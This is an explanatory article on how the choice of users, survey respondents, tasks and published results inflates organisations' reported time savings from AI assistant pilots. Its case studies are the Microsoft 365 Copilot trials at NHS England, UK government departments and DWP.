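# Selection and Advocacy Bias in Organisations' Evaluations of Their Own AI Pilots

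## How the choice of users, tasks and reports can bias a pilot

An AI pilot is a limited, temporary deployment of an AI tool inside an organisation to inform a decision about wider use. Typically, a company or ministry buys licences for an assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings, lets some of its staff use it for a few months and asks them how much it helped. Managers then cancel the licences, renew them or buy them for everyone. The practice is much older than AI. The psychologist Donald Campbell noted in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that "pilot project" was already a familiar political term for a trial programme that would spread to other areas if it worked.

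Several published pilots tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave licences to 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025 (DWP, 2026). Australia's federal government distributed about 5,765 licences across 56 agencies, according to its Digital Transformation Agency.

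At DWP, two of the department's own economists and a social researcher wrote the evaluation, but in other organisations the job may fall to the team in charge of getting the tool into use. Microsoft's customer guide *Assemble your team* recommends staffing a rollout with adoption leaders, who are accountable for user satisfaction and uptake, and champions, who are employees who promote the tool and coach their colleagues. In the same guide, early adopters provide the insights that inform the organisation-wide launch. This is a reasonable way to get software into use but a weaker way to find out whether it is worth buying, because decision-makers hear the first users' verdict through people whose task is to make the launch succeed.

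### The quantity the decision needs

A buyer deciding whether to get the tool for everyone needs to know its average effect across the target workforce, meaning everyone who would get the tool, on the tasks those people actually do. If the outcome is time, each person's true saving is the difference in minutes between the same day's work done with and without the tool. The target quantity is the average of that saving over the whole target workforce. Nobody can observe both versions of one person's day, so every evaluation has to estimate the difference.

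The target quantity is the effect of being offered the tool, which is the average difference between everyone with access and everyone without, whether or not they use it. Someone who would never open the tool counts as zero in this average, and someone who loses more time checking its output than it saves counts as less than zero. When the tool works, this effect is usually smaller than the effect on users, which is the average among people who used the tool because they had access. A finance team that multiplies the effect on users by the full headcount will then overstate the total.

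The target workforce also depends on the decision. If an organisation plans to give licences only to people who ask for them, those people are the target workforce, and volunteers are the right group for the pilot.

### Where the headline drifts away

The most obvious source of bias is the choice of who joins. Selection bias is error that arises because the people, sites, tasks or answers in a study differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. DWP handed out licences first come, first served, often at a manager's discretion or on a colleague's nomination, and gave none to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. Australian participants nominated themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency compared its survey respondents with the whole federal workforce. Service delivery staff made up 25.5% of employees but only 4.0% of final survey respondents, while IT and digital staff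 made up 5.0% of employees and 22.3% of respondents.

Those Australian figures mix two effects, since some users join a pilot and then ignore the survey. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. At DWP, 48% of licence holders answered. A low response rate alone is a poor guide to the size of the bias, which also depends on how far respondents differ from everyone else. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between the non-response rate and the size of the bias. In one of its examples, people who do volunteer work also answer surveys at higher rates, so surveys with low response rates overcount volunteers. The pattern persists within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by age or sex cannot correct it. Volunteering for a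 software trial is different, but it would not be surprising if the staff who put themselves forward were also the ones who fill in the survey.

The choice of tasks can also bias a pilot. DWP asked its users how much time Copilot had saved them per day "on the tasks for which it is used". In interviews, users said they used Copilot for work that suited it and kept to their established methods for the rest; several found it weak in Excel. This is sensible, and staff would do the same after a full rollout, but the estimated saving misleads when the target workforce has a different mix of tasks, or when somebody reads a saving per task as a saving per day. In an invented example, an assistant that takes 20 minutes off a clerk's weekly meeting record saves the clerk an average of 4 minutes per working day.

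Most of these pilots also introduce error by relying on users' memory to measure time savings. A self-reported time saving is the user's own estimate rather than a measurement by a clock or by telemetry, the activity records that software collects automatically. Users must guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and the Digital Transformation Agency warned that these guesses may be too low as well as too high.

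Last, someone decides which results to release. According to Campbell, most administrators prefer to limit evaluation to outcomes they can control, particularly in publications and press releases. If ten teams run pilots and only the three most satisfied write case studies, the average result in those case studies will overstate the average across all ten pilots, even if every reported number is accurate.

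### The formula

Joining, answering and estimation error add up in a simple way. Write

H − T = (P − T) + (R − P) + E

where

- H is the headline, the average saving that survey respondents report;
- T is the target quantity, the average true saving across the target workforce;
- P is the average true saving among the pilot's users;
- R is the average true saving among those users who answer the survey;
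- E is the average error in respondents' estimates, positive when they overestimate.

P − T is then the bias from who joins, and R − P is the bias from who answers. All savings are in minutes per day over a person's whole mix of tasks. Task selection and selective release add further bias, which can't be expressed as simply because it depends on what was left out.

The joining and answering terms each have a formula of their own. For a pilot of fixed size, the bias from joining is, on average,

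P − T = Cov(a, s) ÷ ā

Here s is a person's true saving, a is that person's chance of entering the pilot, and ā is the average chance across the target workforce. Cov(a, s) is the covariance of the two, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. It is positive when the people who would save most are the likeliest to join, negative when they are the least likely, and zero when everyone has the same chance. The bias from answering is

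R − P = (1 − r) × (R − M)

with r the share of users who answer and M the average true saving among those who do not. A response rate of 30% does no harm if the silent 70% save as much time as the rest.

### A worked example

In an invented organisation with 1,000 staff, 200 enthusiasts would each save 30 minutes a day with the tool, and the other 800 would each save 5. The true average is (200 × 30 + 800 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 10 minutes a day.

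The organisation runs a pilot with 100 licences, and 80 of them go to enthusiasts. At the end, 60% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others answer the survey. Each respondent overestimates the saving by 6 minutes.

| Group | Enthusiasts | Others | Average saving, minutes a day | Added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target workforce, true saving | 200 | 800 | 10 | |
| Pilot users, true saving | 80 | 20 | 25 | +15 |
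| Survey respondents, true saving | 48 | 4 | 28.1 | +3.1 |
| Survey respondents, own estimates | 48 | 4 | 34.1 | +6 |

The headline saving is 34 minutes, more than three times the true figure, although nobody has lied. The formulas give the same answer. Enthusiasts have a 40% chance of joining the pilot and everyone else has a 2.5% chance, which makes the average 10%. The covariance between the chance of joining and the minutes saved is 1.5, and dividing it by 0.1 gives a bias of 15 minutes. In the survey, the 48% of users who don't respond save an average of 21.7 minutes, against 28.1 for those who do. Multiplying the difference by 0.48 gives a further bias of 3.1 minutes.

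Most of the gap comes from who joined, so even if everyone had answered the survey, the headline figure would still be 31. Handing out more licences in the same proportions would not help either. The Digital Transformation Agency reported that its sample was large enough to keep the margin of error within 5%, but that margin covers only random sampling error. It does not show whether self-nominated users resemble their colleagues, which the agency listed as a separate limitation.

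If the organisation budgets on a saving of 34 minutes per person per day, it will expect 1,000 people to save about 567 hours a day, but the true figure is 167. Licences for the 200 enthusiasts alone would save 100 hours a day. Licences for the remaining 800 people would cost four times as much and add only 67. If the organisation was considering the smaller purchase all along, it was right to study the enthusiasts, and its mistake was to apply their result to everyone else.

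### Selection needs no motive

The enthusiasts in the example joined because they expected the tool to help them, and they were right. This is called selection on gains, where people who expect to benefit most are the most likely to take part. It requires no manipulation, and would occur even in a volunteer pilot overseen by a neutral auditor.

The best measurement of such an effect comes from outside AI. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2012), the economist Hunt Allcott studied Opower, a company that mails households a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. Opower ran the programme as a randomised trial at each of 111 sites, covering 8.6 million households, so the estimate at any one site was sound. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions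 were too high by about 0.5 percentage points of electricity use, a large error compared with the predicted nationwide saving of about 1.7%. Utilities in environmentalist areas had signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities had also started with their heaviest electricity users, who had more to cut.

Allcott says that starting with the most responsive people is cost-effective when capacity is limited or nobody yet knows whether the programme works. The error is to later treat the early sites as typical.

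Selection can also make a pilot understate a tool's benefits. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test new programmes may already have many good ones in place, so a further programme may add less than it would elsewhere. Similarly, a keen user of other chatbots may gain less from an office assistant than a colleague with no such help. Sometimes the choice of sites is haphazard. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, a review of employment and welfare pilots in England, found that districts were often chosen for convenience, such as how easy they were to persuade, but that districts likely to enhance the effect were no more likely to be in the sample. The direction of any selection bias therefore has to be checked case by case.

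### Advocacy works through ordinary choices

Advocacy bias is distortion that arises because the people who design, run or report an evaluation want a particular result. It is easy to confuse with selection bias because both can arise through the same choices, but they need different remedies. Choosing users at random removes the bias caused by who joins, but an advocate can still choose the questions, the tasks and the quotations for the final report.

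The choice of users, tasks and reports can bias a pilot without any dishonesty. Microsoft's *Copilot Adoption Playbook* gives business leaders advice that any competent project manager might follow. It tells them to consider who uses Microsoft 365 apps the most when assigning the first licences, define specific use cases, find champions to spark interest, and celebrate successes publicly because, it says, success stories drive adoption. In *Build your Champions and Early Adopters programs*, Microsoft suggests recruiting early adopters who are eager to extend their knowledge and likely to become champions. Describing its own Copilot deployment, Microsoft recommends starting with pilot groups "who can validate the experience". Its own first licences went to the product's engineers, followed by sales and marketing.

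This advice is sound for adoption, but if an organisation follows it in a pilot and treats the outcome as an evaluation, each step tends to push the reported benefit above the target quantity. Choosing heavy users of the software raises P above T because they have more to gain. Specific use cases steer people towards tasks where the tool does well. If the organisation celebrates successes, those are the results the board will hear about.

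Campbell used the term "trapped administrators" for people who have committed themselves so far to a reform that they cannot risk an honest evaluation of it. He ironically advised them that the most dependable way to get a favourable verdict was to collect grateful testimonials. These would probably be warmer the more clearly respondents were identified by name, the more directly they gave their answers to the agent of the reform, the more influence that agent would keep over them, and the more the questions dealt with feelings rather than verifiable facts. It also helped if the respondents were a small group that had selected itself or that the agent had picked.

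A staff survey at the end of a software pilot can meet most of these conditions without anyone planning it. DWP surveyed its Copilot licence holders in the second half of February 2025, shortly before their licences were due to expire at the end of March. The same survey asked how much time Copilot saved them and how interested they were in keeping it, and 77% were extremely interested. DWP listed as a limitation that enthusiasm about the trial, or a desire to retain access, may have influenced the answers on time, but no one can tell from the survey by how much.

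### What a comparison group adds, and what chance adds to that

Many pilots collect data only from the people who have the tool, so any change during the pilot looks like an effect of the tool. Campbell gave the example of a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But 1955 had been a record year, which probably prompted the crackdown, and a milder year tends to follow an extreme one anyway. Campbell concluded that the policy did some good, but that at least part of the fall was a return to more typical numbers. An organisation that pilots an AI tool in the team with the worst backlog risks crediting the tool with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

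A comparison group guards against this. It consists of people without the tool, whose results are used to estimate what users would have done without it. Seasonal lulls, reorganisations and rebounds from a bad month affect both groups, so comparing the groups cancels them out. Users also don't have to imagine a day without the tool, provided that both groups report or record how long their work takes.

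A pilot's comparison is weak if keen volunteers use the AI and the remaining staff form the comparison group, because the two groups differed before the pilot began. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences, such as grade or age, but motivation is rarely recorded.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded respects, and these differences are likely to be smaller when the groups are larger. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (December 2024 version) points out that random assignment is comparatively easy with software, since the organisation controls who can log in and when. It gives three options: randomising who has access, randomising who gets access early and who must wait, or giving everyone access and randomising who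 receives encouragement or training. When there are fewer licences than applicants, a lottery is also a fair way to share them out, as Campbell argued for scarce public programmes in general.

Randomly assigning licences among applicants measures the effect on applicants, which can differ from the effect on the whole staff. Suppose 160 enthusiasts and 40 others apply in the invented organisation, and a lottery gives half of each group a licence. If time is measured accurately, comparing winners with losers yields 25 minutes, which is correct for applicants but too high for the whole staff. To get the staff-wide figure of 10 minutes, the organisation must draw its 100 users at random from all 1,000 people, so that everyone has the same chance of selection and the covariance is zero.

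Even if participants are chosen at random, the survey can still bias the result. A random draw would contain about 20 enthusiasts and 80 others. With the same response rates as before, 12 enthusiasts and 16 others would answer, and their average true saving would be 15.7 minutes. The bias from non-response rises from 3.1 to 5.7 minutes, because a mixed group leaves more room for respondents to differ from non-respondents. Adding the 6 minutes of overestimation gives a headline figure of about 22 minutes, which is much better than 34 but still about double the true average of 10.

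### Harms that stay out of sight

The same choices can make a tool look safer than it is. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a narrowed artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and institutions with low previous death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues (1998) then examined the records of 113,300 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The risk of death around the operation was 43% lower at hospitals that had taken part in the trials than at hospitals that performed few such procedures. Even at the trial hospitals, deaths were substantially more common than the trials had reported. Allcott notes that drugs might have been better for some patients at other hospitals.

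A pilot of an office assistant can screen its users in a similar way, though office work is very different from surgery. DWP's interviewees were generally confident in Copilot's output when they knew the material well enough to check it, and they habitually reviewed and edited what it produced. A new recruit who cannot tell a wrong summary from a right one faces a different risk, and a pilot made up mostly of experienced enthusiasts will include few such recruits. A pilot's small size adds to the problem, because an error that affects one user in several thousand will probably not occur among a hundred.

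## The NHS England Copilot pilot: an average drawn from nominated case studies

By October 2025, more than 30,000 staff at 90 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England had tried Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 21 October the government announced the result in a press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. According to the release, Copilot could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day "or more", which adds up to five weeks per person per year. A full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours of staff time a month, and the NHS put the financial saving at millions of pounds a month "based on 100,000 users".

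The release did not explain where the 43 minutes came from, but it quoted Darren Hardman, the head of Microsoft in the UK, as saying "a reported 43 minutes every day". In the trade press, Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) described the results as based on participants' self-reported time savings.

In June 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service, announced that it would give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and support staff. The announcement, *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, cited the trial and its figure of 43 minutes. Each trust, the type of organisation that runs NHS hospitals, would get licences according to its headcount, typically starting at about 2,000. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* valued the deal at roughly £120 million and noted that nobody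 had independently verified the 43-minute figure or published the method behind it. DWP, by contrast, published a full evaluation of its own trial of the same product.

### The report behind the figure

A freedom of information request later led to the release of the report containing the figure, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, a second-hand account that draws on an article in the magazine *Private Eye* (issue 1682). Office Watch, a website about Microsoft's office software, sells its own books on using AI and has long criticised the marketing of Copilot. Its article includes no reply from NHS England, Microsoft or Accenture, the consulting firm it names as the report's author.

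By this account, the 43-minute figure came from 86 case studies, although another passage of the report gives the number as 69. The participating organisations had nominated these cases as successes. Staff estimated their own time savings, and nobody measured them. The same document also reported savings of 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month.

Hardman's word "reported" and Digital Health's description both confirm that the savings were users' estimates. The claims about the number of case studies, the nominations and Accenture's authorship come only from Office Watch and *Private Eye*. Office Watch also counts the 86 case studies as 86 people, about one in 350 of the pilot's users, but the number of people may be higher because a case study can describe a whole team.

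Office Watch goes further and says in its headline that the real saving is 12 minutes a day, equivalent to 4 hours a month. It notes that the tax authority, HMRC, found a similar figure using a stronger method. But HMRC's staff do different work, and Office Watch does not explain whose savings the 4 hours describe or how Accenture calculated them. The lower figure is a good reason to doubt the 43 minutes, but it is a weak basis for a new estimate because it could be either the average for all users or the saving on a single kind of task.

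### From 43 minutes to 400,000 hours

The press release's figure of 43 minutes saved per day comes to about 15 hours over a month of 21 working days. At that rate, 100,000 users would save 1.5 million hours a month, nearly four times the 400,000 that the government announced. The announced total works out to 4 hours a month per user, the lowest of the savings that Office Watch found in the report.

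Other figures in the release also add up to close to 400,000 hours a month. It lists 83,333 from note-taking in meetings, 271,000 from summarising email chains and another 13,200 without naming a source. The meetings figure equals five minutes times one million meetings, roughly the NHS's monthly total, so it looks like a projection from the volume of meetings and an assumed saving for each, rather than a sum of what pilot users saved. Applying the 43 minutes to only the 30,000 people already in the pilot also gives a total near 400,000, but the release attached the total to "a full roll-out".

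| Basis | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes a day, 100,000 users | 43 min × 21 days × 100,000 | 1,505,000 |
| 4 hours a month, 100,000 users | 4 h × 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Savings listed by activity | 83,333 + 271,000 + 13,200 | 367,533 |
| 43 minutes a day, pilot users only | 43 min × 21 days × 30,000 | 451,500 |

Outsiders can't tell which route the government took without seeing its working. But the two routes that suit a full rollout don't use the 43-minute figure. If the government took either of them, it advertised a large saving per person alongside a total that implies a much smaller one.

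The savings of "hundreds of millions of pounds" promised in the release fit the larger time saving better. At an assumed £20 per hour of staff time, 400,000 hours a month are worth £96 million a year, and 1.5 million hours a month are worth about £360 million. However, the promised savings may be based on more than 100,000 users.

The conversion to five weeks a year is a smaller exaggeration. It is correct only if people save 43 minutes on all 260 weekdays. With 35 days off for leave and public holidays, saving 43 minutes a day comes to 4.3 weeks of 37.5 hours.

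By June 2026 the total had changed again. NHS England wrote that the trial showed potential savings of millions of hours a month, but Microsoft (2026) wrote of millions of hours a year in its release about the same deal. The monthly figure is possible with 505,000 users. They would save 2 million hours a month at 4 hours each, or 7.6 million at 43 minutes a day. NHS England did not say how many users its figure assumed. The Health Secretary, James Murray, was more open about a similar calculation for a different AI tool. In the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee's *The Work of the Department* (2026), he scales up a pilot result to all of England's emergency departments and calls this "projection maths".

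### Where selection entered

The first selection happened when organisations and staff joined the pilot, and its effect is unknown. The announcements don't explain how the 90 organisations came to take part or how they handed out licences. Jacob West, Microsoft UK's head of healthcare, wrote in *Why AI could be the best medicine for the NHS* that adoption came "from the wards and offices up". If that also describes how staff got their licences, keen users probably got them first, and the pilot would have favoured people likely to benefit most before anyone nominated a case study.

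Nomination probably biased the average much more. Survey users decide for themselves whether to answer, and some dissatisfied ones do, but if Office Watch is right, the organisations in this pilot chose whose savings would count, and they chose successes. The formula for the bias from answering, (1 − r) × (R − M), still applies, with r as the share of users whose savings went into the average. If the 86 case studies each represent one person, r is about 0.3%. The bias is then almost the entire gap between the average savings of the nominated users and those of everyone else, and the pilot's size doesn't reduce it.

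A hypothetical example shows how nominated case studies can inflate an average. Thirty thousand users in 90 organisations is about 333 per organisation. Suppose that in each organisation 33 users save 43 minutes a day and the other 300 save 8. The average across all users is about 11.5 minutes. But if each organisation nominated one of its 33 as a case study, the case studies would average 43 minutes, even if every one were accurate.

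The estimates also add their own error. Turning the time saved on one successful task into a daily figure requires an assumption about how often the task comes up, and a person describing a success may well have a busy day in mind.

Then someone chose a figure for the press release. This is the only stage whose effect on the headline figure can be calculated, and the calculation depends on Office Watch's account being right. By that account, the 43 minutes a day is 10 minutes higher than one alternative in the report and about 32 minutes higher than the other. Choosing the highest of several estimates raises the headline figure even when each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

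The wording removed the remaining caveats. "Per staff member" extended the result from nominated users to the whole workforce. In October, the claim was that Copilot "could save" 43 minutes. By June, the summary at the top of Microsoft's release said that using Copilot "saved users 43 minutes", although the text below kept the older wording. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026) also reported that the tool had saved staff 43 minutes. A reader who saw the figure only in June would reasonably have taken it for a measurement across 30,000 people.

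### An evaluator with a commercial interest

Office Watch describes Accenture as a major Microsoft partner that sells Copilot implementation to the UK government. A favourable report could therefore help create work for its author. Accenture also had a reason to defend its own choice of software. The Next Web reports that it gave Copilot to all 743,000 of its employees and invested heavily in training and support to get them to use it.

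None of this proves that Accenture distorted anything. The lower figures are known only because they appear in the report that Accenture is said to have written, which counts in the firm's favour, since an author trying to hide them could have left them out. On the evidence so far, the largest identifiable distortion came afterwards, when someone chose the 43-minute figure for publication.

Office Watch does not report what NHS England asked for, so it is unclear whether the method was wrong or only the way the result was presented. If NHS England ordered success stories to encourage adoption, asking organisations for nominations was the right method, and a firm that installs Copilot was well placed to collect them. In that case, the mistake was to present the average of those stories as the finding of a 30,000-person trial. If NHS England ordered an evaluation, the method was wrong, and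 an author who stood to gain from a good result had little reason to object to it. Medical researchers have studied the link between sponsorship and favourable results across many trials, but a single report cannot show what a disinterested author would have found.

Microsoft and the government also had a stake in the result. Microsoft was selling the licences, and its UK head said in the government's press release that the trial "proves the extraordinary potential of AI". The government had a productivity target for the NHS and a ten-year plan that relied on technology to help meet it. An independent author would have removed Accenture's interest, but Microsoft and the government would still have chosen the headline.

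### Selective release of other results

NHS England has had similar trouble with a data platform from Palantir. It had published a list of 137 trusts that supposedly benefited from the platform. According to *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026), it took the list down after 29 of those trusts, about a fifth, said they barely used the platform. A contract extension was under discussion at the time.

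*Miracles happen*, a post on the blog Trust the Evidence, examined nine other AI success stories that NHS England had promoted and found no links to any underlying evaluation. A separate search for evidence found, as the strongest support for any of the nine, a hospital's service evaluation of note-taking software. The post is openly sarcastic, and an evaluation that two critics cannot find may still exist. Its complaint is still fair, because a reader can't judge a success story without knowing how many sites tried the same thing and got less out of it.

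Sometimes there is no evaluation to release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Accident and Emergency Departments* (2026), an MP or peer asked the government in January 2026 for an independent evaluation of AI systems for emergency departments. The government had promoted the systems in a press release eight days earlier. The minister replied that there were no plans for a formal independent evaluation.

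### What the case studies could show

Case studies are useful for other purposes. One well-documented example is enough to show that Copilot can save a medical secretary time on meeting minutes. A varied set shows which jobs to look at more closely, what training people needed and what got in the way. West describes a "living repository" in which organisations trialling Copilot collect ideas from staff. It contains hundreds of uses, such as answering freedom of information requests and documenting critical incidents. For a trust that already has licences, such a collection may be more useful than any average.

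The nominated case studies could also have guided a smaller purchase. If the successes clustered among secretaries and managers, NHS England could have bought licences for those jobs first and measured the savings there. But nominated successes don't show what share of users had a similar experience, or how much time others lost correcting poor output. They are also poor evidence about harm, since an organisation is unlikely to nominate a user whose summary left out a patient's allergy.

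### The figure's part in the purchase

In October 2025 NHS England planned to work with trusts to consider wider use. In June 2026 it announced an agreement that "follows" the trial, and the 43 minutes was the main evidence it presented. Office Watch writes that this figure helped to justify the deal, but the public record supports a weaker statement. Neither announcement includes a business case, so it is unknown how much weight NHS England gave the figure relative to the price or other evidence.

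NHS England's planners may have expected a much smaller saving. The Next Web reports an internal estimate that the 43-minute saving would free the equivalent of about 3,600 full-time staff for patient care. If 505,000 people each saved 43 minutes of a 7.5-hour day, the total would be equivalent to about 48,000 full-time staff. The 3,600 figure works out to only about 3 minutes a day for each of the 505,000. The planners may have heavily discounted the 43-minute figure, or counted only the time that would go to patient care.

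A price of £120 million for 505,000 people is about £238 each. Even if that paid for only one year, with staff time valued at £20 an hour, the licence would cover its cost once the average user saved 12 hours a year, or a little over 3 minutes per working day, leaving aside the cost of training. The purchase could therefore be a good one even though the evidence for it was poor. But the nominated successes can't show whether the average user saves that much, because the average depends mostly on people whom nobody would nominate, including those who never open the tool.

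NHS England had reasons to move quickly. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, members complain of promising pilots that never spread and of innovations that take nine to 16 years to reach routine care. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill opened the session by saying the government wanted innovation to be "properly evaluated" and then "adopted at scale". NHS England's digital chief Rob Thompson described a slower route for another tool, an AI system that directs patients to the right service, with a local trial covering 23,000 patients, then about 200,000 people in London, then a national rollout in April 2028.

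The Copilot rollout offered a similar opportunity. Microsoft described a 12-month onboarding plan that would reach 200,000 users in the first six months, which would have left about 300,000 people waiting. If the order had been random, the people still waiting would have been a comparison group at almost no extra cost. NHS England, however, expected to reach more than 500,000 staff by October 2026. Neither organisation's announcement mentions any such comparison.

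## The UK cross-government Copilot trial: one survey, and one department that counted the extra work

The UK's central government was more open than NHS England about how it calculated its figure for Copilot. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including DWP, HMRC and the Home Office, had a licence. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave a headline average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. The conversion to days is reasonable because it implies about 225 working days a year, which allows for holidays.

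The Government Digital Service (GDS), the central digital unit that organised the trial, calculated the 26-minute figure from a survey that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the three months. Respondents chose a band for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS counted the top band as 60 minutes, used the midpoint of each other band and averaged the results. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

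Counting the top band as 60 minutes pulls the average down a little, because some people in that band may have saved two hours. But the survey had no band for lost time, which pushes the average up. A user who spent ten minutes a day correcting Copilot's mistakes had to give the same answer as one who noticed no difference.

GDS had no comparison group. It spread the licences across departments roughly in line with their staff numbers, but this did not make the people who received them representative of their departments. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, gave most of its licences to volunteers.

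### How far the missing answers could move the average

The survey covered 36% of the 20,000 licence holders. If the other 64% saved no time, the formula for the bias from answering gives 0.64 × 26, or about 17 minutes a day, and the average across all licence holders would be about 9 minutes a day.

Nine minutes is the lowest average consistent with the respondents' answers, provided that those answers are accurate and that the non-respondents did not lose time on balance. It is implausible that all 12,885 non-respondents saved nothing. If each had saved an hour, the average would be 48 minutes. The survey alone can't narrow the range from 9 to 48 minutes.

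Usage records can narrow it somewhat. GDS had them for 14,500 users, and for most of the trial about 80% had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. Only 2% of survey respondents had not used it at all. The two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who didn't use Copilot mostly didn't answer the survey either. If a fifth of all licence holders were inactive and saved nothing, and active users who skipped the survey saved as much as those who answered it, the average saving would be about 21 minutes.

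Even that may be too high, because using Copilot once in 30 days was enough to count as a user. At the Department for Business and Trade, Microsoft's dashboard showed that about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. In the GDS survey, 39% of respondents said they used it several times a day. The first figure covers one department and the second covers twelve organisations, and people may overstate their own use. Still, a gap like this is what we would expect if heavy users were more likely to answer the survey. If light users also saved less time, the true average would be below 21 minutes.

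GDS listed several circumstances that might have affected the trial, such as its fixed end date, users' workloads, the Christmas holidays and changes to the product. Most of these could have lowered adoption, and none concerns who answered the survey. GDS ran the trial as part of a government initiative to drive AI adoption, so it may have thought more readily of reasons for a low result than for a high one. It did warn readers that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how staff had spent the time they saved.

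### A diary that allowed for losses

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 of the licences and designed its own study, which it described in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers, and the remaining 30% went to a random sample of the department's UK staff, drawn to represent each directorate and grade.

DBT asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, listing every task for which they used Copilot. It also wanted diaries from people who had not used the tool. The department received 312 diaries and had permission to analyse 300, a response rate of 32%. Those 300 diaries listed 1,424 uses. For each use, staff recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also answered two questions that GDS did not ask: whether they had used Copilot's output,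 and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

The answers determined how DBT counted the time:

- If the user kept the output and would have done the task anyway, the saving was the estimated time without Copilot minus the time taken with it.
- Otherwise the saving was negative, and equal to the whole time taken.

In a hypothetical case, an official spends 20 minutes generating a picture for a newsletter with Copilot and guesses that drawing it by hand would have taken two hours. Subtracting one from the other gives a saving of 100 minutes. But without Copilot the newsletter would have had no picture, so DBT's method records the 20 minutes as extra work, a loss rather than a saving.

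The correction changed some results a great deal. The figures below are DBT's average savings in hours per task, for ten of its categories.

| Task | Uses in the diaries | Simple subtraction | Unused outputs counted as losses | Unused outputs and extra tasks counted as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
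| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 82 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Most of the saving on drafting remained because staff had to write those documents anyway. The saving on brainstorming fell by three quarters, mainly because many of the sessions would never have happened without Copilot.

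DBT did not publish a saving per person per day, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying each average by the number of uses, then dividing by 300 diaries and five working days, gives about 56 minutes a day from simple subtraction. Counting unused outputs as losses reduces this to about 47 minutes, and counting the extra tasks as well reduces it to about 24. Unused outputs and extra tasks therefore offset more than half of the apparent saving.

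The diary result of 24 minutes is close to GDS's 26 minutes, although the methods have little in common. Respondents to GDS's survey may have allowed for wasted effort when they chose a band, or the agreement may be a coincidence. Like the survey, the diaries lack data from licence holders who did not respond. If those who returned no diary saved nothing, the average saving falls from 24 minutes to less than 8.

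DBT's correction can also be too harsh. An extra task may be worth doing, as when someone summarises a meeting that would otherwise have gone unrecorded and a colleague then relies on the summary. The method correctly counts the time this took but gives the summary no value. The diary also recorded time for the whole task, so if an official spent ten minutes on a useless draft and then two hours writing the document by hand, the entry could appear as a loss of more than two hours.

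A few large savings strongly influenced the averages. In DBT's plots of the raw data, every type of task was centred around zero hours saved, with most of the extreme values on the positive side. A typical use saved little, but a minority seemed to save several hours. The average is still the right figure for a budget if those hours are real, but they are respondents' guesses. Some respondents had also entered minutes in a field meant for hours. The evaluators removed the cases they could identify, but a saving of 2 minutes recorded as 2 hours would have looked plausible.

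GDS respondents reported saving 19 minutes on creating presentations, yet few licence holders used Copilot in PowerPoint. GDS saw this as a sign that training could produce further savings. Selection on gains would produce the same pattern if most people tried Copilot on slides, found it poor and gave up, leaving only those it worked for. That would fit the DBT diaries, in which users were satisfied with 54% of the presentations they recorded, the lowest share for any task.

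### Eleven people under observation

DBT knew that keen users might overestimate their savings, so its researchers watched some staff at work. They recruited six people with Copilot and five without. Three from each group analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide. The other five, three of them with Copilot, summarised two reports and wrote a short email about them. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored the anonymised work from 1 to 5.

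| Task | Accuracy, with / without Copilot | Quality, with / without Copilot | Minutes and seconds, with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 10:47 / 18:30 |
| Summary of two reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
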